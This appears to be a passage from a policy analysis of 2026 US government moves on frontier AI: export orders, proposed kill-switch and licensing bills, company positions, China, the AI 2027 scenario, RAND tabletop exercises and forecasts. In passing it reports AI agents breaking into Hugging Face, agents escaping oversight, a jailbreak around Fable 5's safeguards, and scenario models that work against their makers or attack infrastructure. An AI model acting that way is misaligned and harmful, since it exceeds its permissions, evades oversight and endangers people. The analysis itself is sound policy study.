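| Known federal action | Binding order within a day or so | None | Request to pause research |

Actual harm is the worst explanation for the pattern, since the only incident with a real victim led to no known federal action. Bad relations with a company don't explain it well either, because the NSA asked OpenAI to stop its cryptography research too.

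An agency's existing legal powers seem to affect how officials act more than whether they act. Commerce had export law and sent an order, while the NSA had no clear power over private research and made a request. After the break-in, no agency had an obvious legal power to use. Export law did not fit because Hugging Face is an American company. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and prosecutors would have struggled to find a person who intended the break-in.

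Fear of a foreign adversary would explain the government's responses to all three incidents. It would also explain the joint advisory on Chinese distillation in September, although that advisory put no restrictions on American developers. But timing would explain the responses just as well. In June and the autumn, officials could still prevent something by having a company withhold a model or stop a line of research. By the time OpenAI identified its agents on 21 July, the attack had been over for more than a week.

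Three cases can't separate these explanations. If none of the four features mattered and a coin toss decided whether a feature was present in each case, any one feature would have a one in eight chance of matching the pattern of action, no action, action. The chance that at least one matched would be 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%. The features were also chosen with the outcomes already known, which makes a match easier to find. And if officials quietly imposed terms on OpenAI in July, the contrast disappears. A case in which agents broke into a defence contractor without any foreign involvement would be more informative. If Washington then restricted the developer, fear of an adversary could not be the whole explanation.

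### What candidates campaigned on

The midterm campaign gave politicians a reason to talk about AI, and they focused mostly on its domestic downsides. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races, often attacking Republicans for backing tax breaks for data-centre developers. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime.

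Republicans also used the issue. A super PAC that Trump backs attacked Democrats over their ties to data centres. (Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.) Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, a fear of the technology itself rather than of a foreign power. Hashim and colleagues describe no campaign themes about Chinese spies, stolen model weights or terrorists using chatbots.

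### The money and the results

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Frontier developers or their leaders funded both sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network, and Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind the Public First network.

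| Network | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races it picked; most wins in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier laboratories | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Make AI-industry money toxic | All six of its targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | The same | All five of its targets lost |

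*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes a statement from Public First that called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did badly, but the results follow party much more closely than views on AI. Democrats won both houses and flipped more than 40 House seats. Nearly all the Republicans that either side backed in competitive races lost, whatever their views on regulation. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

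The two groups that spent against candidates saw all of their targets lose, but that record is less impressive for the same reason. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involve ten people, and nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a much larger spending total, but that total includes the cryptocurrency industry, so it is a poor guide to AI politics.

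Money can still have an effect if politicians believe it does. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that the AI super PACs were already changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Members of Congress who feared the industry's money in 2025 have less reason to fear it now, even if the wave explains most of the election results.

### Did AI decide the election?

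Hashim (2026) thinks in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped fuel Democratic victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes those victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

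The two readings are closer than they sound, since an issue can help a party without deciding the result. The South Carolina Senate race is the best single case for the stronger reading. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a seat that her party had long thought out of reach. But Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas, so a national swing could also explain her win. Comparing the swing in districts with data-centre disputes and in similar districts without them would give much stronger evidence than any one race. Until someone does that, Hashim's reading is safer, because it explains the results by the national swing alone.

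### Where public pressure points

Voters' worries about AI mostly concern jobs, children and electricity bills. The security measures came from a few officials in the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House, who did not need public approval and mostly avoided public attention. There is no sign that an opinion poll prompted the June order or the request to pause cryptography research.

Public pressure over data centres works against one of the security agencies' aims. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity, according to Hashim. Bans on that scale might slow frontier models more than a 30-day review would, and they would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Officials who want the US to stay ahead of China may end up defending the industry from voters while tightening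 control over its models.

Public anger could still help the security agencies indirectly. It makes restrictions on AI companies popular whatever their purpose, so a president who orders another shutdown would risk less at the polls than he would have in 2025. It also gives Congress a reason to pass a law on frontier models, and security officials can add requirements to a bill that voters want for other reasons. If a hostile state used a stolen American model to cut off a city's electricity, voters and the security agencies would then have the same reason to demand control.

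## Congress, the companies and the argument about China

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but its members had drafted bills that would go well beyond what the Commerce Department did in June. Most of these members worry mainly about AI escaping its developers' control and less about foreign spies. Security officials could still gain the powers the bills would create.

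### Four bills

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the serious proposals. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft in June and introduced its core in July. The bill would require developers to write safety frameworks, report incidents and accept outside audits. *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "a visibility bill at heart". Trahan revised it in November. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

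The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working way to slow them or shut them down, and would let the government order developers to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

| Bill | Who decides | Trigger | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Commerce secretary; licensed private auditors do the checking | An emergency | Release and, in the July text, a developer's internal use |
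| MONITOR | A new Commerce regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Every release of an advanced model | Any release it has not approved |
| SAFE | Commerce secretary and CAISI, with government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet a government standard, or a serious and immediate danger | Release, internal use and overly fast growth in capabilities |
| Kill Switch | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | The system itself, by slowing it or shutting it down |

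MONITOR would create standing approval, which is level 4. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider SAFE the strongest of the bills because it also covers research. Under SAFE, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources used to build them, and require human oversight of the work. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research, which is level 5. FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act would mainly create a permanent power to issue orders like the one Commerce sent in June. Unlike an export order, an order under either bill would clearly cover American users.

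Much depends on how the final texts define the events that trigger them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later nobody has settled which incidents it covers. Defining "catastrophic harm" could take as long.

#### Appeals

A new law would give companies a better chance in court than export law does, even if it said nothing about appeals. The Administrative Procedure Act allows court challenges to federal agencies' decisions unless Congress exempts them, as it did for most export controls. SAFE's sponsors also promise "due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalising the administration's current practice.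 The result would be roughly the same, but a developer refused under MONITOR would at least have a decision to challenge.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that Politico published in October, would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. The judge would give no deference to Commerce or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Had the bill been law in June, Commerce would have needed to prove its case against Fable 5 with a report that outside experts found unimpressive. It would probably have lost, or at least taken much longer than an afternoon. Under FRONTIER or SAFE, the secretary could have acted that evening and left Anthropic to sue afterwards.

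#### State law

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The hardest part of the negotiations has been whether a federal law should override these state laws, which is known as preemption. Obernolte had wanted to block most state AI laws, and Trahan wanted more oversight. The June draft offered preemption in exchange for more oversight. LawAI, a legal research group, joked that everyone hated the compromise, but it thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

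The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws. This makes the bills easier for Democrats to support but removes what many Republicans were getting in return. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

### Why no bill has passed

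Senators from both parties wanted to regulate AI, and in September they were negotiating a safety bill that Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected within days. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senators said that three other proposals were not moving: a kill switch bill from John Kennedy, a Republican; a safety bill from Josh Hawley, also a Republican; and a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

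House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 29 September, one senator's objection stopped an AI bill in the Senate. The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote, saving days of debate, but only if no senator objects. The objection shows that Senate leaders had not set aside time for an ordinary vote, but not how much opposition the bill had. The companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House the same day, giving opponents of a law an alternative to cite.

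The administration has also begun asking companies to do some of what the bills would require. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Audits are a central requirement of the FRONTIER Act, so the White House may object less to audits than to a law that binds it as well as the companies.

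#### What January changes

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control both houses. They will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get a vote and be able to issue subpoenas. A subpoena might force the release of the secret testing framework. That alone could change company behaviour, because developers would learn whether they had all received the same terms.

Control of Congress doesn't remove the main obstacles to a law. Every pending bill expires with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to start again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats are far short of both numbers. When the House draft came out in June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that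 the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

Congress is more likely to act by attaching a few provisions to a bill Trump wants, such as the annual defence bill. Requirements for laboratories to report stolen model weights or meet security standards would be easier to pass this way than a general licensing system, because Republicans who dislike regulating business often make exceptions when the aim is to counter China.

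SAFE's timing is also a problem. Most of it would take effect 18 months after passage. If Trump signed it in July 2027, that would be January 2029, the month he leaves office. Only the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and it would go to the Commerce secretary, whose office issued the June order. Democrats who think that order was partly political may hesitate to give the same office a stronger power.

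### What the companies want

The leading developers now ask Congress for rules, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' main policy statements. The last column lists the parts most related to security.

| Company | Could the government block a release? | Security provisions |
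|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, through a new agency | Report stolen weights within 15 days |
| OpenAI | Not addressed; CAISI would do the testing | Federal government handles national-security review |
| Google | No; developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Appears to defer to federal authority |
| Microsoft (2023) | Yes, by refusing a licence | Cloud providers must know their customers |
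| Meta | No; rejects review before release | Cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents |

Meta is less hostile to government access than its last place in the table suggests. It proposes giving officials partly trained models, along with technical staff. Officials would see a model earlier than under the White House framework, but would have no power to hold it back. If the government mainly wants warning of what is coming, early access might be more useful than 30 days with a finished model.

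Three of the companies went further on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for:

- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits;
- evaluators inside the laboratories;
- a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one;
- government authority to block training as well as releases.

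Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which laboratories would prove their safeguards before each step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. That week Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

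Anthropic's positions are hard to reconcile. In June it wanted an agency with explicit power to block a dangerous release. Its leaked draft in October required Commerce to win in court before blocking a release, let auditors certify themselves and gave Commerce no way to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Six weeks later Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop training.

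Hashim reads the draft as an attempt by Anthropic to protect itself from a government that had just punished it. This is the best explanation, and Anthropic could still be sincere about the danger. A company can believe that someone should be able to stop a model and still fear the people who would make that decision. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

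#### Rules for whose benefit?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a company selling many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion on research, but 20% for one that spends $100 million. Pielemeier and colleagues also cite objections from competitors, including Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

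The usual reply is to exempt small companies. FRONTIER covers only developers that invest heavily in AI research, and one of its Republican sponsors described them as a "handful of companies" in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. An exemption largely answers the complaint about cost. But safety advocates reply to Sacks that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Both replies are reasonable, but they conflict, because some of the models that nobody can withdraw after release come from smaller developers, and covering those developers would impose the costs Sacks describes.

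An approval system could exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. A developer that hosts its model can satisfy an inspector by promising to monitor users and repair the model later, but one that publishes the weights can't promise either. Google joined a July statement supporting open weights, which suggests that not all large developers want open models excluded.

The capture theory predicts that the leading companies will ask for rules that hurt rivals more than themselves. Audit requirements fit this prediction, but a pause before using a new model for research does not, because it would slow the company with the best model most. Anthropic's October draft doesn't fit well either, since cheap, self-certified audits would hardly keep anyone out of the market. Critics complained that the draft required too little of Anthropic, but that would be a different kind of self-interest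 from the one Sacks describes.

#### Are these requests for security control?

The companies mostly want to prevent accidents and loss of control, and to have predictable rules. Their requests that directly address hostile states, such as reporting stolen weights and checking cloud customers, are modest and leave the developers in charge.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a July statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asked Washington to support an international effort to build the ability to slow automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. In response, members of Congress proposed a bill that would have CAISI track how far AI systems are improving themselves. An official worried only about China might well resist the international effort the signatories wanted.

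A government that could block training for safety could also block it for security, and the bills don't require it to ask the companies which reason they had in mind. In a September letter to Senate leaders, signed with other groups, ARI (2026) argued for binding standards mainly by citing incidents in which agents had escaped oversight, but it also invoked national security. Members of Congress with either motive can vote for the same text.

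### China as a reason to hurry and to restrict

The administration has used the rivalry with China to argue both for and against intervention. Trump cited it as his reason for postponing the executive order in May, and weeks later Commerce made it part of its case for restricting Anthropic's models.

The argument for speed is weaker against controls that only delay a model's release than against those that also slow research. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. If open models trail closed American ones in hacking by four to seven months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July, a month is between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. But a developer can still use its model and train the next one during a 30-day review, so the lead in research need not shrink. The company loses revenue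 and customers' feedback, which could eventually slow it, but that is a smaller loss than a full month of the lead.

Amodei's proposed pause is a harder case because it restricts research. A wait of 60 to 90 days equals half to three quarters of a four-month lead, though the actual loss could be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But if a developer waited after each of two models in a year, and the newest model was essential to the work, the delay could reach four to six months. A unilateral pause might then use up the lead. Anthropic partly recognised this in earlier proposals, which suggested a treaty with China on slowing self-improving AI, modelled on SALT, the American and Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles.

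The strength of the argument for restriction also depends on the measure. Well-designed security for model weights does little harm to American developers' business abroad, while holding back a hosted model gives Chinese companies an opening in foreign markets.

#### What the June order cost abroad

The June shutdown cut off foreign customers over a dispute they had no part in, and Commerce then let selected American institutions regain access first. At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. The shutdown showed hospitals and ministries abroad that Washington could switch off an American model without warning and without accusing its users of anything.

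There is less evidence that customers then left. Singapore, RUSI's example of a foreign buyer that turned to Chinese models, had done so before the order. A foreign buyer that distrusts Washington may distrust Beijing at least as much. With open weights, it can run the model on its own computers, where neither government can switch it off. Since the strongest open models are Chinese, lost trust in American hosting is likely to benefit Chinese developers, even among buyers that distrust China.

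Contracts would be better evidence, because they would show whether foreign governments that renewed their American services after June added a backup model, and who supplied it. The customers who were cut off lost trust, but the size of the commercial damage is unknown.

#### Would China slow down too?

Opponents of control often assume that only the United States would restrain itself. Two Chinese developments in late 2026 bear on that.

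On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

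China's draft restricts the transfer of a model but not hosted access, almost the reverse of the June order, which was aimed at hosted access. The draft shows that Beijing also wants to keep advanced AI from foreigners, but it doesn't require any Chinese developer to train more slowly. It also leaves developers able to publish a model's weights, the route that worries American officials most, and Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks after the draft appeared.

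China's official warnings are more relevant to slowing down. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

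The Qiushi essay makes it less plausible that Chinese leaders are unaware of the danger. Its warning could be insincere, since warnings are easy to issue and China would benefit if this one persuaded Americans to slow down. But Qiushi is written mainly for party officials, and would be an odd place for an argument meant only for foreigners. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, restraint is the better choice once the chance that a rival holds back exceeds one in nine, so even a modest sign that China sees the danger matters.

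However, it doesn't show that China would hold back. No Chinese developer is known to have delayed a frontier model on safety grounds at the government's request. One such delay, visible from outside China, would be stronger evidence than several essays. Until that happens, the claim that only the United States would slow down is still defensible, though weaker than it was in the summer.

### What accelerated and slowed intervention in 2026

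Government intervention sped up mostly because of discoveries about what models could do, and politicians' decisions caused most of the delay. The events below vary in importance, and some led only to proposals.

Accelerated:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which led an administration that disliked AI regulation to reconsider.
- 11 June: Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce issued its order the next day, the clearest case of an event producing federal action.
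- 26 June: OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so officials learned that a request could be enough.
- July: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No known federal order followed, but sponsors of the later bills cite such incidents.
- July: more than 1,300 AI company employees signed Pacing the Frontier, which prompted a House bill.
- Autumn: Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used encryption, and the NSA asked them to pause the research.
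- 30 November: Amodei asked for government power to block training, which made it harder to describe such a power as hostile to the industry.

Slowed:

- May: Trump postponed the executive order, citing the lead over China, and the White House weakened it.
- 2 June: the order he signed disclaimed mandatory licensing, as Sacks had wanted.
- 30 June: Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, before a court could rule on them and before Congress had to respond.
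- Mid-September: 11 AI bills had cleared House committees without reaching the floor, and senators saw no movement on theirs.
- 29 September: one senator's objection stopped a bill on the day the companies signed an accord with no penalties.
- November: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act appeared without Obernolte's name on it, which left the bill with the longest history short of its leading Republican.

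## Scenarios, exercises and forecasts

Before June 2026, people tried to work out how Washington would treat frontier AI by writing detailed scenarios, putting officials through simulated crises, and asking forecasters for probabilities. The events of 2026 partly test all three methods.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), follows a fictional American developer called OpenBrain month by month as it races a Chinese rival to superintelligence.

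In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional AI company OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because only the president can realistically stop it. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to do so. In February 2027 someone in the administration suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. Officials put military and intelligence staff on the company's security team, and later demand security clearances and wiretap employees. In October a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers. After a public backlash, the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to manage the company jointly.

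| Step | In the scenario | In reality, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract with a leading developer | Late 2026 | July 2025; the relationship broke down in February 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | August 2027: a plan to take rivals' data centres for OpenBrain | February 2026: a threat to make Anthropic drop its terms of use |
| Government takes a model off the market | Not before the story splits into two endings in October 2027 | June 2026 |
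| China steals a frontier model's weights | February 2027 | No public confirmation |
| Security clearances for researchers | May 2027, for everyone working on OpenBrain's models | Under discussion, for cryptography only |
| Officials help to manage a developer | October 2027 | No |

Real officials intervened earlier than those in the scenario, and over a different concern. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts selling a model in July 2027 that, according to outside evaluators, could help amateurs design a biological weapon if someone stole the weights and retrained it. The government thinks terrorists with those weights might destroy civilisation, but it allows the sale because the hosted version resists jailbreaks. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off public access to Fable 5 over one narrow jailbreak. The scenario's government depends on a single favoured company with a clear lead.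 The real government had less to lose by switching off Anthropic's models, because it was in court with the company and other American developers were close behind.

The Pentagon's threat to use the law against Anthropic also came 18 months before officials in the scenario start planning to use it. The scenario's officials use the law to help the leading developer, but real officials first used it to threaten one. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab* (jhallard, 2026) interprets the threat as the start of a longer contest over how much influence the government can have over the laboratories.

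The footnote about Congress and the courts being too slow has held up fairly well. Congress passed no law on frontier models in time to matter, and Commerce lifted the June order before any court ruled on it. But Judge Lin blocked one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic within weeks.

The scenario is more useful for its account of who would act and why than for its dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, a co-author said that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true but gives people something specific to examine. The timeline was close to what its authors considered the single most likely outcome, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

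*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the team's own review, found that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the joint committee would form 46 months after publication instead of 30, in February 2029, a month after Trump leaves office. This date assumes that government action slows in proportion to AI progress, but in 2026 the government acted sooner than the scenario expected, and in response to weaker models. The 65% figure also covers only 2025, and FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, reports that two AI 2027 authors moved their dates earlier again at the start of 2026.

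FutureSearch's forecasters had expected slower progress than the scenario described, partly because they thought the government would intervene. The government did intervene, but its June order did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

Public pressure is still far below the level in the scenario. By October 2027, a fifth of Americans in the scenario call AI the country's most important problem, compared with 3% in the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll.

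### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials facing an invented crisis and talk through what they would do. RAND has run 52 sessions on advanced AI across nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the programme and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. The 50 players were seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had no senior officials, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts.

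The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time, so they looked for measures that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

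Several things besides uncertainty about the attacker held them back. They doubted that the government could shut down selected systems, didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and had no plan to follow. They also thought the government would need the AI companies' help to analyse the agents, because most of the experts work there.

The players' three priorities were faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a plan written in advance. None of these restricts what a developer may build or sell. This is mild evidence against the idea that a crisis leads straight to government control of the laboratories, but the exercise's format may explain it. The players discussed options that their fictional staffs had presented, and a group trying to stop an attack in progress has little reason to spend its two hours on licensing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from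 the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), on another RAND exercise about AI and biological threats, lists monitoring of proliferation and more counterintelligence among the capabilities proposed. These are closer to guarding a laboratory's secrets, but they still leave it in private hands.

The longest-running academic game is Intelligence Rising, in which players run governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on 43 games over four years. They found that races between players were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that company and national interests were hard to align. Their evidence is mainly what the people running the games observed, so it is better for identifying recurring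 problems than for counting how often players made a particular decision.

Exercises like these are good at exposing confusion. The RAND players worried about analysis, which did prove difficult in June 2026, when officials had to judge a jailbreak based on Amazon's report and an NSA check that took less than a day.

Exercises provide very little evidence about how often anything will happen. RAND put the attack into every session, so the sessions contain no information about the chance of an attack. The players' choices do not give probabilities either. If three of the four groups had voted to seize a laboratory, that would not make the chance of a seizure 75%, because all four groups saw the same briefing and none had to face a court, an election or a falling stock market afterwards.

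### Forecasting questions

Forecasters give probabilities, but few of their questions cover the powers that matter here, and most of the available estimates predate the June order.

In October 2025, volunteer forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance of a formal federal veto over frontier AI deployment before 2028. In April 2025, Manifold's page for *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025* listed a question on which people betting play money gave a 50% chance that developers would need a federal licence by 2028. Requiring a licence to develop a model is, if anything, more drastic than a veto over its release, so the difference probably reflects who was answering more than disagreement about policy.

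Forecasts of a government takeover vary almost as much. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20%. Octagon AI (2026) summarised a real-money Kalshi market that stood at 40% for a deadline one year later. The Kalshi market required "operational control" of a private AI company or project.

| Question | Source and date | Participation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
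| Formal federal veto over deployment before 2028 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 128 forecasters | 10% |
| Mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 114 forecasters | 25% |
| Licence needed to develop frontier models by 2028 | Manifold, April 2025 | Not stated | 50% |
| Control of an AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 82 forecasters | 20% |
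| Operational control of one before 2030 | Octagon AI, April 2026 | 419 contracts | 40% |

Forecasts of a takeover also depend on what counts as "control". In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* relayed reports that senior officials had discussed taking shares in major AI companies. A minority stake would not meet the Kalshi definition, but some people would call it soft nationalisation. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* (2024) gave soft nationalisation of at least one frontier company a 75% chance, but only three people had answered.

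IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated who would build the first AI above a very high threshold, assuming that someone built it in the United States by 2035. On average, they put the probability of a government-led project at 34%, and the forecasters alone put it at 28%. Aschenbrenner's prediction of such a project by 2027 or 2028 was still unresolved in June 2026.

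#### Did forecasters see the June order coming?

Forecasters saw that pressure was rising, but apparently no public forecasting question covered an order like the one Commerce sent. The closest was in a survey that ended on 10 June, two days before the order. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Commerce's order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models. Forecasters who expected a later date had argued that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its publication, and Commerce's order largely fits that description.

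Traders on the betting site Polymarket had a similar problem with the executive order. They were betting on whether Trump would create a federal process for reviewing the public release of new models by 30 June. Struct's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30* shows the odds at about 25% on 3 June, the day after he signed Executive Order 14409, so traders evidently doubted that a voluntary framework would count. Prediction Market Starter Kit's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by* (2026) shows them at 27% on 17 June, five days after the export order. That order was the most forceful federal action of the year, but it barely moved the market because the bet was on a review process and Commerce had acted without one.

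Other forecasts were harder to fault, because one outcome can't show whether a probability was right. X-Risk Daily reported in May that the forecasting group Sentinel put the chance of federal rules on the release of all new frontier models by 3 November at 32%. No such rules appeared. After the June order, traders on Kalshi gave a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore access before 1 July and a 67% chance that it would do so before 10 July. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, missing the earlier deadline by a day. In early July, Orrery's *The market moved* showed a 31% chance that the government would remove another Anthropic model from public access in 2026. No such removal is known to have happened.

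### A worked estimate

A simple calculation can show which disagreements matter most. It estimates the probability that, by the end of 2028, a federal agency will have binding power to block the release of any frontier model to Americans as well as foreigners. The June letter does not count because it legally covered only foreign users.

Congress could grant this power in a new law, or officials could claim it under existing statutes. Both are more likely after a serious attack that officials publicly blame on AI. All the percentages below are invented for illustration.

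| Step | No attack | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a bill containing the power | 30% | 70% |
| The president signs it | 30% | 70% |
| **Route through Congress** | **9%** | **49%** |
| Officials claim the power under existing law | 25% | 60% |
| Courts leave it in force | 40% | 60% |
| **Route through the executive** | **10%** | **36%** |
| **At least one route succeeds** | **18%** | **67%** |

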